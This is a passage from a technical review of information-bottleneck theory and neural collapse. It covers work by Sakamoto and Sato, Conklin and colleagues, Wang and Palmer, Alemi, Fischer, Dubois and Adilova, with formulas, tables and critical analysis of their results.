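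Rounding makes the rate finite but not necessarily small. Saxe and colleagues note that standard 32-bit numbers already amount to about 2³² bins per unit. Even if a network rounded each of 512 features to one binary digit, the features together could still carry up to 512 bits.

A finite rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to the shape of the features. Adilova and colleagues illustrate this with simulated classes of points scattered around random centres. Strong noise lowers the information about the input even when each class is widely spread, while tight clusters lower it because the points are close together. Only the tight clusters count as neural collapse. In a comparison of about 500 trained models, information about the input and neural collapse did not have a simple relationship.

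### Neural collapse as a source of late compression

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, use the shrinking of each class to explain two late changes in training, the compression phase and grokking. In grokking, a network's accuracy on new data improves suddenly, long after it has learned the training examples.

They divide all features by the length of the longest feature vector, so that growth in overall size has no effect, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. Let V be the average squared distance between these rescaled features and their class mean. They prove that

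I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

Within a class, the noisy features have at most the entropy of a Gaussian with the same spread. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the bound on superfluous information, which shrinks as V does. With V = 0.01, the bound is 0.72 bits at σ = 0.1 but 72 bits at σ = 0.01. It is therefore weak for very small noise unless the classes have almost completely collapsed.

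The explanation of grokking uses the same spread. If the mean of a class lies at distance m on the correct side of its boundary with another class, the chance that a new input of that class crosses the boundary is at most V/(V + m²), where V is now the spread of that class. Tighter classes therefore lower the limit on the error rate. The limit is loose. With ten classes and every mean three standard deviations from each of its nine boundaries, it allows an error rate of 90%. Another theorem links the spread of new inputs to that of the training examples. The gap between the two shrinks as the number of examples per class grows, but it also depends on the sizes of the weights.

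These bounds explain why late collapse would help, but not why it should come late. For that, Sakamoto and Sato analyse training by gradient descent on squared error with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For a step size η and a penalty strength λ, they derive two times:

- The training loss becomes small after about (1/η) log(1/ε₁) steps, where ε₁ is the target for the loss.
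- The spread within classes becomes small after about (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂) steps, where ε₂ sets how closely the last two layers' weights must match.

Reducing the weight decay λ tenfold leaves the fitting time unchanged but makes collapse take ten times longer. Weight decay slowly brings the weights before and after the feature layer into balance. Once the outputs for a class agree and the weights balance, the features for that class must nearly agree too.

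The theorem builds on a 2025 result by Jacot and colleagues and needs strong assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, and layers must not widen after the second. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never falls to zero, and the starting weights must meet a further condition. The two times are upper limits. Collapse will have happened by the later time, but the theorem does not rule out an earlier collapse, so a long delay is possible but not guaranteed.

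Their main experiment trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images for 300,000 steps, with starting weights eight times their usual size. The spread within classes fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted the training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The estimated superfluous information also fell, and when weight decay was strong it fell slightly later than the spread. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The networks did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because the first layer had only 200 units and the activation was ReLU. The results therefore support the predicted pattern more than they support the proof.

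To estimate mutual information, Sakamoto and Sato first reduced images and features to four numbers each. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. A separate measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size in bits.

The delay did not always occur. A convolutional network on MNIST fitted the training images and improved on new ones at the same time, because its classes were already compact when it finished fitting. Small transformers showed no grokking on MNIST or on three text-classification datasets. In the MNIST transformer, the rescaled spread and test accuracy followed different trends. Sakamoto and Sato attribute this to class means that had not yet separated. In a ResNet18 trained normally on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, estimated superfluous information did fall after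 the network had fitted them.

Another 2025 study, by Ting Han and colleagues, found that neural collapse came before the improvement on new data and so could not fully explain it. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the study's measure of collapse combines the spread within classes with the separation between class means, and that this separation increases early, as the network fits the training set. The two groups therefore disagree about which part of collapse matters.

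### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models, which are much larger networks. These models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and train by predicting the next token. X is the text up to a given token, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the model's internal vector for that token, at every layer instead of only the last. Most long passages occur only once, so the study replaces X and Y with short runs of one to four tokens.

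The estimator is a soft form of binning. It scales each internal vector to length 1, compares it with 100 random directions, and assigns it mostly to the nearest ones. Averaging these assignments over all vectors, and separately over the vectors that share the same token, gives two entropies. Their difference is the information that the token gives about the direction. The study divides by log 100 and averages over layers, so the scale runs from 0 to 1, with 1 equal to 6.64 bits. The estimates come from 10,000 samples of web text. Conklin and colleagues say the estimates are useful for comparing models but may not match the true entropy.

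In OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and saved copies from throughout its training, information about both X and Y first rose. As the loss began to level off, information about X fell while information about Y held up, and the model moved towards the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion version drifted slowly away from the line. The larger of two models from the older Pythia family, trained on about 7% as much text, was still gaining information late in training. Changing the text sample or halving the number of directions did not change the pattern in OLMo2 7B.

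Finished models from several families also clustered near the line, and more closely when the estimates used longer runs of tokens. For a model near the line, most of the measured information about the preceding text is matched by information about the following text, but the model does not necessarily predict without loss. The highest estimated rate among finished models was 0.15, while the information shared by neighbouring tokens was about 0.7 in the largest case that Conklin and colleagues could calculate. The models are therefore on the rising part of the curve, far from the corner where prediction becomes lossless.

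The data-processing inequality guarantees I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) only if X contains everything the model uses to compute Z, so the line is not a strict limit here. A model's vector depends on all the preceding text, so it can in principle carry more information about the next token than about the current one. Some estimates for runs of four tokens did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

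The estimated information about the current token can also fall without the model losing anything, if vectors for the same token spread out because the model represents its context in more detail. The comparison of finished models fits this reading, since those with a smaller share of their information about the current token and a larger share about the preceding few tokens did better on benchmarks.

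Across 47 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, information about the following token alone did not predict the average score (correlation 0.08). The correlation was −0.38 for information about the current token and 0.52 for the ratio of the two amounts, which measures closeness to the line. The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how much information the vectors contained about which of two answers people had preferred. The preferred answers were often also the more correct ones, so this measure may partly reflect knowledge. For instruction following alone, closeness to the line barely predicted the score (0.07). These are correlations among finished models that differ in their data and training methods, and nobody changed a model's compression while keeping the rest the same.

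## A direct test in contrastive classifiers: neural collapse as a compact label code

Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues measured on training images, helps a classifier on new images. In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, Wang and Palmer (2023) suggested that collapse helps when it turns the features into a compact code for the label that still allows lossless prediction. They looked for such a code in networks trained on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

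### The problem and its solution

Wang and Palmer describe the last stage of training as the problem

minimise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − d,

where Y is the training label. The constant d is small if training accuracy levels off just short of 100%, and it tends to zero if the training error does.

They mention a derivation from the rate-invariance theorem of Dubois and colleagues, and one can be reconstructed in a few lines. If the input determines the label and the label is the only thing to be predicted, the label itself is a maximal invariant, M(X) = Y. Limiting the excess risk H(Y|Z) to d bits means I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − d, and the theorem gives the lowest rate as H(Y) − d. At that rate I(X;Z) equals I(Z;Y), so the features carry no superfluous information. Replacing the inequality with an equality, as Wang and Palmer do, gives the same minimum rate, because any further label information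 would require a higher rate.

Dubois and colleagues point out that this special case is of little use for compression, since it amounts to compressing the labels. It is more interesting as a description of a trained network. A fully collapsed encoder has a rate of H(Y), so it solves the problem exactly, with d = 0. We need to test how close real features come to this solution.

### Supervised contrastive training

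Ordinary training compares an image's features with one weight vector per class. Supervised contrastive training compares images with each other. For an image with features z_i and another image of the same class with features z_p, the loss is

−log₂ [ exp(z_i · z_p) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a) ],

where the sum runs over the other images in the batch. Training averages this over all partners of the same class, usually after dividing the similarities by a temperature. Suppose the batch holds a cat, a second cat and a dog, and the first cat's similarity is 1 to the second cat and 0 to the dog. The second cat's share of the total is 0.73, and the loss is 0.45 bits. Moving the cats together or the dog away lowers it. Only after this stage does anyone train a linear classifier, on frozen features.

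Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural and Minority Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that, for balanced classes, the features with the lowest contrastive loss are well known to show neural collapse. Real networks only approach collapse. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), supervised contrastive training drives the features towards collapse, but the linear classifier added afterwards discards the structure. Wang and Palmer used balanced datasets and a ResNet50 encoder with 2,048 features per image. They took collapse to begin when training accuracy steadied at about 98%.

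### Two networks that agree up to a matrix

Nobody can solve the bottleneck problem exactly for real photographs and their labels. Wang and Palmer replaced it with a problem about two networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starts. They assumed that the two sets of features, Z₁ and Z₂, obey

Z₁ = A Z₂ + ξ,

where A is a fixed matrix and ξ is Gaussian noise.

The assumption draws on a theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020). The theorem covers models that give answer y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is a vector of M features of the input x and g(y) is a vector for answer y. Such a model is linearly identifiable if, whenever two versions give the same answer probabilities for every input, the features of one are the features of the other multiplied by an invertible matrix.

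The proof is short. In one model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers a and b is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x), because the totals cancel. If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

Each pair of answers gives one such equation. If M pairs have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, solving their equations gives f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x).

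The requirement of M independent differences is called the diversity condition. Roeder and colleagues point out that K classes give only K − 1 independent differences, so a classifier's features can have at most K − 1 dimensions if it is to meet the condition. *Exponential Family Attention* (2025) repeats this limit. A classifier with 2,048 features needs at least 2,049 classes to meet the condition, so one with ten classes does not.

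*All or None* (2024) gives a small example of what goes wrong otherwise. A model with two features chooses among three words, whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding any amount to the first feature changes all three scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. A second model can add a wavy function of the input to that feature and make identical predictions, yet no matrix maps one model's features to the other's. A ten-class classifier's 2,048 features can change along at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting its predictions.

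Roeder and colleagues mostly tested cases that the theorem covers. They tested supervised classification only on simulated data, with 18 classes and two features, and after about 4,000 training steps a matrix related the features of two networks almost perfectly. They also trained self-supervised networks on CIFAR-10, where agreement grew with the amount of data and the size of the network. In four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layers agreed more closely than earlier layers.

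In a contrastive loss, the possible answers are other images, so their number is not limited to ten, and the condition could hold early in training. But it requires the differences between those images' features to span all 2,048 dimensions, and after complete collapse they span only K − 1. The theorem therefore gives the least support in the phase where Wang and Palmer rely on it. Their statement of the theorem has a related slip, since it requires an invertible matrix of rank K, which is possible only if the features have K dimensions.

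Collapse offers a simpler explanation for the agreement between the two networks. If each network's class means form a simplex, rotating and rescaling one set of means maps it onto the other, even without the theorem. Wang and Palmer measured agreement with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each network's features, whose values correlate most strongly across images, then the next such pair, and so on. On both CIFAR datasets, the K leading correlations did not improve significantly until collapse had set in, and then they rose and became more uniform, as one would expect if collapse itself produces the agreement.

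### The Gaussian bottleneck and its thresholds

A linear relation with Gaussian noise is attractive because Chechik, Globerson and colleagues solved the bottleneck exactly for Gaussian variables in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2005). The best compressed features are a noisy linear projection of the input onto its canonical directions.

Let ρ be the correlation between one canonical direction of the input and its partner in the relevant variable, and let β be the price of a bit of rate, as before. (Wang and Palmer's β is the reciprocal.) It pays to keep the direction only if β is below ρ², and the direction then receives

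½ log₂ [ (1 − β) ρ² / (β (1 − ρ²)) ] bits.

As the penalty on rate falls, directions enter the code one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the labels. Each enters at its own threshold, also called a phase transition. The table gives an example with three directions.

| Correlation ρ | Joins when β falls below | Bits at β = 0.5 | Bits at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 3.19 |
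| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 2.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 |

The transitions do not depend on the exact measure of information. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, found a similar series of transitions after replacing mutual information with measures based on two other divergences.

If every direction has the same correlation, all the thresholds coincide. Wang and Palmer connect this to the simplex, whose directions are also all equivalent. They propose that accuracy levels off once the optimal solution has passed all K transitions.

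Network features are not Gaussian, so they used a copula version of the method, which Melanie Rey and Volker Roth had developed. It replaces each feature value with its rank among all images, and each rank with the matching point on a bell curve. The middle value becomes 0, and a value with a quarter of the images below it becomes −0.67. Each step is reversible, so the mutual information between the two networks' features stays the same. If the transformed features are jointly Gaussian, the exact solution applies to them. Wang and Palmer then solved

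minimise I(Z₁;T) − (1/β) I(Z₂;T),

where T is a compressed version of the first network's features, kept the leading directions, and checked how well T predicts the class of test images.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet32

On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they kept as many dimensions as there are classes. In a third test, they trained the networks on ImageNet32 and used the frozen features to classify CIFAR10 images.

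| Training data | Test images | Accuracy, all 2,048 features | After ranking | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 93.8% (10 dimensions) |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 | 75.9% | 75.6% | 73.5% (100 dimensions) |
| ImageNet32 | CIFAR10 | 95.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% (70 dimensions) |

Compression lowered accuracy by about two points on each CIFAR dataset. On CIFAR10, this raised the error rate by half, from 4.1% to 6.2%. With the ImageNet32 features, the ranking step caused most of the drop, and the reduction to 70 dimensions lowered accuracy by only another 0.7 points.

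During training, the class means in the compressed features moved towards equal lengths and the angles of a simplex, much as they did in the full 2,048 dimensions. Most of the ten directions for CIFAR10 had a scale within 10% of the average. The ImageNet32 networks did not collapse on their own 1,000 classes, but the 70 directions they needed for CIFAR10 were about as uniform in scale. Wang and Palmer describe these 70 directions as a simplex with 70 corners, but the corners can't be the class means, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions.

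They also compared which test images the two networks classified correctly. The table shows their figures next to those for two networks of the same accuracy whose errors were independent.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the two networks | Both right | Both right if independent | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 95.4% and 95.8% | 93.0% | 91.4% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
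| CIFAR100 | 75.7% and 76.0% | 69.2% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet32 | 56.8% and 56.5% | 56.4% | 32.1% | 43.1% | 18.8% |

The 93% overlap on CIFAR10 is only slightly above the 91.4% that independent errors would give. The shared mistakes are more informative, occurring at about nine times the chance rate. But they are weak evidence for a linear relation between the features, because some photographs are blurred, odd or mislabelled, and almost any classifier will get them wrong.

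The ImageNet32 row is strange because one network is right and the other wrong on only 0.5% of images, against 13.3% on CIFAR100, even though the ImageNet32 networks did not collapse. Wang and Palmer treat the row as further support for linear identifiability and do not discuss how close the agreement is.

### What the two networks share

Wang and Palmer solved a bottleneck problem in which the second network's features stand in for the label, and neither the photograph nor the label itself appears. T therefore keeps whatever the two networks' features have in common, including the background if both networks encode it. T is a label code only if the class is all that the features share. Comparing I(Z₁;Z₂) with H(Y) would test that, but they report no such comparison.

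Their results hint that the networks share more than the label. With ten classes, the class means vary in only nine directions. If all ten compressed directions have similar scales, the networks must also share some variation within classes, about as closely as they share the differences between class means.

The Gaussian formula would not give a reliable estimate of I(Z₁;Z₂) in any case. Suppose two ideal networks each have ten class means that form a simplex, and independent noise lowers the correlation between the networks to 0.99 in each of the nine directions. The clusters are still far apart compared with their width, so the networks share only the class, which is 3.32 bits. A Gaussian with the same correlations would share ½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.99²)) ≈ 2.83 bits in each direction, or about 25 bits in total. Replacing feature values with their ranks does not fix this, because stretching each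 feature separately still leaves ten clusters.

The thresholds also differ. When the input determines the label, the optimal rate jumps once, from zero to H(Y), as β falls below 1. In the Gaussian solution, each direction starts at zero bits, and its rate grows without limit as β falls. Phase transitions between two networks' features are therefore not phase transitions of the classification problem.

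### Few dimensions are not few bits

A single 32-bit number can distinguish all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, while a fully collapsed network can spread 3.32 bits of label information over 2,048 features.

Wang and Palmer do not estimate I(X;Z) or I(X;T), but their accuracies give, through Fano's inequality, a lower bound on the information about the label. With 93.8% accuracy on ten balanced classes, the features must contain at least 2.79 bits about the label. With 73.5% accuracy on a hundred classes, they must contain at least 4.05 of a possible 6.64 bits. These are also lower bounds on the rate, but the results give no upper bound.

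It is also unsurprising that ten dimensions can classify ten classes, because a linear classifier uses the features only to compute ten scores. Storing those scores would reproduce its answers exactly, whether or not the network had collapsed. A ten-dimensional code that loses two points is therefore not lossless, and it does worse than simply storing the scores.

The result is informative because the compression step chose the ten directions without using labels. It kept the directions on which two separately trained networks agreed most, and these held nearly all the information the classifier needed. That is good evidence that class membership dominates what the two networks have in common. Some of this was bound to happen because both networks had learned from the same labels, but the test could have failed if they had agreed more strongly on lighting or colour.

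The 70 dimensions are consistent with the same interpretation. Networks trained on 1,000 other classes share many features that are irrelevant to telling cats from trucks, so the CIFAR10 information appears further down the list. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR10 labels would still use only ten scores.

### From training labels to test labels

The original problem's constraint applies to training labels, but the claim is about new images. Wang and Palmer connect the two by arguing that if the training labels contain all the information about the test labels, then features that determine the training labels also determine the test labels.

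Read literally, the condition fails, because the labels of separately drawn images are independent and share no information. It is more sensible to take it to mean that both sets follow the same rule and that the network has learned it. But this assumes what the theory was meant to explain, which is whether the network has learned a rule that carries over. A network that had memorised randomly assigned training labels would satisfy the constraint equally well but could not predict the labels of new images.

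The constraint is also easy to satisfy. A deterministic network that gives every training image different features holds all H(Y) bits about the training labels before training begins. Training accuracy measures how much of that information the classifier can use, so a plateau in accuracy is weak evidence of when the information reached its maximum.

Their remaining evidence for better generalisation is that the accuracy of the compressed features rose during training, but a network's accuracy usually rises during training however its rate changes.

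### Is the simplex an optimal source code?

Wang and Palmer conclude that the simplex is optimal for source coding, and present this as an addition to Papyan and colleagues' result about channel coding. A fully collapsed simplex does attain the minimum rate, but so does any other arrangement of K distinct points, so the rate is no reason to prefer the simplex.

The simplex they found in the compressed features could also be a by-product of the method. The Gaussian solution rescales the canonical directions so that their variances depend only on the correlations. When the correlations are nearly equal, the class means have nearly equal spread in every direction. For K balanced and tightly clustered classes, the only arrangement with equal spread in all K − 1 directions is a simplex. Class means that were unevenly arranged in the original features would therefore look like a regular simplex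 after compression. The simplex in the full 2,048 dimensions does not have this problem, but others had already established that result.

The case for the proposal is strongest when it doesn't rely on the simplex. Variability collapse lowers the superfluous information towards zero, a fully collapsed balanced classifier solves the stated problem exactly, and the directions two networks share mostly encode the class. Sakamoto and Sato later gave stronger support for the first point by bounding I(X;Z|Y) directly from the spread within classes, without a second network or a Gaussian approximation.

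Wang and Palmer's paper is still a preprint, last revised in June 2024, and appears to have no published replication or direct reply. Related work has gone in other directions. Cheong's (2025) thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, replaces the information-theoretic bottleneck with neural collapse, which avoids having to estimate bits. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) treats the collapse of a class to one point as a fault, because it makes images of the same class harder to tell apart, and gives guidelines for avoiding it.

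## Controlled experiments: training with the rate limited

The loss in ordinary training has no rate term. When a network's estimated rate falls during training, many of its other properties are changing too, so it is hard to tell which change matters. Controlled experiments add a penalty on the rate to the loss and compare networks that differ only in the size of that penalty, so a consistent difference between them is an effect of the penalty. This comparison can't show that ordinary training limits the rate by itself. The control networks, trained without the penalty, are better evidence on that question because researchers can estimate their rate in the same way.

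### A bound on the rate

Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces it with an upper bound that is easy to compute. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature instead of a single value, and the network samples the feature from the corresponding bell curve. The noise makes the rate finite, and training adjusts the amount of noise.

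The rate is the average over inputs of the divergence D(p(z|x)‖p(z)), where p(z|x) is the distribution of the features for one input and p(z) is their distribution over all inputs. Computing p(z) would mean running the encoder on every possible photograph. Alemi and colleagues substituted a fixed distribution r(z), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every feature, which gives

average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)).

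The last term is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the rate, and penalising the left side also limits the rate. Training minimises the log loss plus β times this bound. A feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the bound and carries no information about the input. If a photograph gives the feature a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound for that photograph is 3.3 bits. Precise features increase the penalty, so training keeps them only where they lower the log loss by enough to offset it.

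On MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of test images and the best penalised network 1.13%, a difference of 25 errors in 10,000. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Above β ≈ 0.01, the rate fell below log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the error rate rose sharply because the features could no longer identify all ten classes.

For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues took 1,536 features from a network already trained on its 1,000 classes and trained a small bottleneck network on top. With β = 0.01, it reached 80.12% accuracy using about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, the same network used more than 10,000 bits per image and reached 78.87%. The rate penalty therefore improved the bottleneck network's accuracy, although the original network did slightly better than either, at 80.4%.

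On both datasets, accuracy was best at a rate well above the label's entropy, which is about 10 bits for ImageNet. Some of the excess may come from the bound. A network whose features form ten tight clusters has a rate of 3.32 bits, but the bound can be far higher because a single bell curve fits ten clusters poorly. The control network reached 10,000 bits for a different reason. With no penalty, training shrinks the noise towards zero, which raises the rate. Log loss alone did not appear to push this network towards 10 bits.

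### Penalising only superfluous information

A penalty on the whole rate also falls on the label information, which the classifier needs. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the superfluous information:

minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

Before any bounds are applied, this is the old problem with a different weight. Splitting the rate in I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) gives (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y), so γ = (1 − β)/β, and Fischer's recommended setting, γ = 1, is β = 1/2. The two methods differ in how they bound the rate. The new one replaces the single r(z) with a Gaussian b(z|y) for each class, learned by a second small network, and the penalty is the average of D(p(z|x)‖b(z|y)). This penalty exceeds I(X;Z|Y) only by the mismatch between the Gaussians and the classes they model, and ten Gaussians can fit ten clusters. The ideal penalty is also zero for any number of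 classes, so its value is an upper bound on the superfluous bits that remain.

Fischer compared the two penalties on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten balanced classes, using networks with only four features. He trained 60 networks, with four runs each of an ordinary network and of seven strengths of each penalty. At γ = 1 the estimated rate under both penalties settled at 3.32 bits, the entropy of the label, H(Y). The estimate is a lower bound, so the true rate may be a little higher. The conditional penalty gave better accuracy at every strength, even though the estimated rates were almost the same. At γ = 1 the networks with the unconditional penalty were noticeably less accurate, and Fischer reads this as a sign that some of their bits were not about the label. A rate equal to H(Y) therefore does not guarantee that the features encode only the label.

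On CIFAR10, a large network trained with γ = 1 reached 97.51% test accuracy, against 97.06% with a much weaker limit on superfluous information. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, at 93.6% against 91.9%. This is modest evidence that a tighter limit helps, because each figure is the best of three runs, picked by test accuracy, and the comparison included no unpenalised network of the same size.

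In another test, Fischer replaced the Fashion-MNIST training labels with fixed random ones. Ordinary networks began to memorise them after about 40 passes through the data, but networks with either penalty learned nothing in 100 passes unless the penalty was very weak. The rate limit cannot be the whole explanation, because each training image still determines its random label. Grouping the images into ten clusters, one per random label, would need only 3.32 bits and would be the best solution of the penalised problem on the training set, but training did not find it. One possible reason is that a network memorising images one by one has to tell many of them apart before its log loss falls much, so the penalty for the extra bits rises before the loss improves.

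### Compressors with an entropy model

The Gaussian bounds limit the rate during training but produce no compressed file. Dubois and colleagues, who proved the rate-invariance theorem, used a method that does produce one. Their encoder rounds each feature to one of a set of levels, and an entropy model trained alongside it assigns each rounded vector z a probability q(z). A standard coder can store z in about log₂(1/q(z)) bits. The average length is never below H(Z), which is never below I(X;Z), so the entropy model also gives an upper bound on the rate. In a comparison on photographs, a simple entropy model and the Gaussian bound of Alemi and colleagues gave rates within about 1% of each other when the compressors kept all the information they needed.

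The loss adds a distortion term to this rate. Because the compressor has to serve unknown tasks, the distortion measures how hard it is to identify the original image from the code of an altered copy. Two compressors use this idea. The reconstructing compressor encodes an altered copy, such as a rotated digit, and is trained to reproduce the unaltered original. The contrastive compressor is trained to pick out another altered copy of the same original from a batch of other images, so it doesn't need to generate an image.

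In a small example, the inputs are points in a plane and the tasks ignore horizontal position, so a compressor can save bits by discarding it. A conventional learned compressor, which tries to reproduce each point, needed 4.86 bits. The reconstructing compressor divided the plane into horizontal stripes and needed 2.93 bits to record the vertical position about as accurately.

On MNIST, Dubois and colleagues changed what counted as an altered copy. In the last row of the table, any other training image of the same digit counts as a copy, so everything except the label is irrelevant.

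| What counts as a copy | Reconstructing compressor | Contrastive compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts, shears and rescalings | 185.3 bits, 96.2% accuracy | 256 bits, 95.3% |
| Larger shifts, shears and rescalings | 79.0 bits, 97.9% | 131 bits, 97.8% |
| Any image of the same digit | 5.7 bits, 99.1% | 5.9 bits, 97.8% |

For the last row, the optimum is the entropy of the digit, 3.32 bits, and the compressors came within 2.4 and 2.6 bits of it. For the other rows, the optimum is the entropy of the unaltered digits, which is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the 79 bits is waste. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

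They also trained an encoder with the distortion term alone before compressing its features. With the larger shifts, the compressed features took 477 bits with the reconstructing compressor and 358 with the contrastive one, against 79 and 131 when the rate was limited from the start. Accuracy was about the same either way. In these runs, features learned without a limit contained a good deal of information that the tasks did not need, or stored information in a form that was hard to compress.

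STL10 is a harder dataset, with 96 by 96 pixel photographs in ten classes and a large unlabelled set for training compressors. The contrastive compressor used 121 times fewer bits than PNG, a lossless image format, and classifiers were right on 80.8% of test images with either one. WebP, a lossy format made for human viewers, used 13 times fewer bits than PNG and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Classifiers that used the reconstructing compressor's features lost 16.1 points, probably because an averaging step in its encoder discards the position of objects.

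### Compressing CLIP

A contrastive model trained without a rate term already has most of the parts of a contrastive compressor. Dubois and colleagues started with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions. If we treat a caption as an altered copy of its image, CLIP's features should keep roughly what a caption would mention. The researchers froze CLIP and trained only an entropy model and the rounding precision, using a small set of unrelated photographs.

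On ImageNet, the compressed features took about 1,350 bits per image. A classifier trained on them was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the uncompressed CLIP features at 15,200 bits. A comparable network that read the original JPEG files, at 1.49 million bits each, reached 76.1%. A tighter limit reduced the rate to 963 bits and accuracy to 76.0%. On seven other datasets, the same compressor used between 1,210 and 1,490 bits per image, but accuracy fell more on some of them, such as PCam, a set of tissue images, where it fell from 84.5% to 80.9%.

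The 1,350 bits are about 135 times the entropy of an ImageNet label and about 30 times the 45 bits of the ImageNet bottleneck that Alemi and colleagues trained. The second ratio is rough because the networks differ. It is large mainly because Alemi and colleagues trained their bottleneck on the ImageNet labels, while the CLIP compressor had no labels and had to use the same code for car models and tissue samples.

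Accuracy is an imperfect test of lossless prediction, because it also depends on what a particular classifier learns. Dubois and colleagues therefore looked for images with identical codes but different labels, since no classifier could get both images in such a pair right. They found none on the CLIP datasets and concluded that prediction was lossless there. A similar check on STL10 found that all their compressors had kept the full label information, including those that lost 16 or more points of accuracy. Classifiers could not easily use the label information in those features.

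The check is weak at these rates. ImageNet's training and test sets contain 1.33 million images, or about 9 × 10¹¹ pairs. If each image received a random 60-bit code, the chance that any two shared a code would be less than one in a million. Random codes would therefore pass the check but be useless for new images. The check would be demanding for the six-bit MNIST codes, where thousands of images have to share each code. At 1,350 bits, the classifier's accuracy on new images is much better evidence.

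### Less information with looser classes

The simulated classes of Adilova and colleagues showed that a low rate can come from tight classes or from strong noise. With two features, the trade-off has an exact formula. The images of a class scatter around its centre with variance s² in each direction, and the encoder then adds noise of variance n². The superfluous information is

I(X;Z|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits.

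Only the ratio of the two variances matters, while the width of the class depends on their sum.

| Scatter of the images, s² | Noise, n² | Width of the class, s² + n² | Superfluous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 6.7 bits |

The first two networks keep the same information, but the second's classes are a hundred times tighter. The third has the tightest classes and keeps the most information.

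Adilova and colleagues compared roughly 500 trained networks across eight pairings of architecture and dataset, using four image datasets and one of news articles. For half of the pairings, they used Fischer's conditional penalty at seven strengths. For the other half, they used continuous dropout with fixed noise and a loss term that encouraged or discouraged tight classes. Their measure of looseness is the spread within classes divided by the squared distance between class means, so neural collapse drives it towards zero.

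With the conditional penalty, networks with tighter classes tended to carry more superfluous information about the input. The rank correlation between looseness and superfluous information was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. In the dropout networks the correlation was weaker, at −0.46 on training data. The relation was also nonlinear. Among DenseNet models trained on CIFAR100, some with tight classes had a high rate and others a low one.

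This is the opposite of what Goldfeld and colleagues found when they added noise of a fixed size, but the two-feature model accounts for both results. If the noise is fixed and training draws the images of a class together, compression increases as the classes tighten. Under the conditional penalty, the encoder can also lower the rate by adding noise, which widens the classes. Sakamoto and Sato's bound, which limits superfluous information by the spread within classes, also assumes fixed noise.

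The correlation could also change sign between training settings. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three of the dropout set-ups, which differed in how well the networks fitted the data. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, but they leave this to future work. Under the conditional penalty, accuracy tracked tightness closely, and weak training produced both loose classes and low accuracy. In the dropout networks, accuracy was almost unrelated to either quantity.

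The dropout networks also provide evidence about ordinary training, since dropout is common and these networks had no penalty on the rate. Their estimated rate was several orders of magnitude larger than the entropy of the label. Estimates in so many dimensions are unreliable, and according to the paper, its results depend on the choice of estimator. However, the error would have to be enormous for the true rate to be near log₂ K.

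### Two penalties at once

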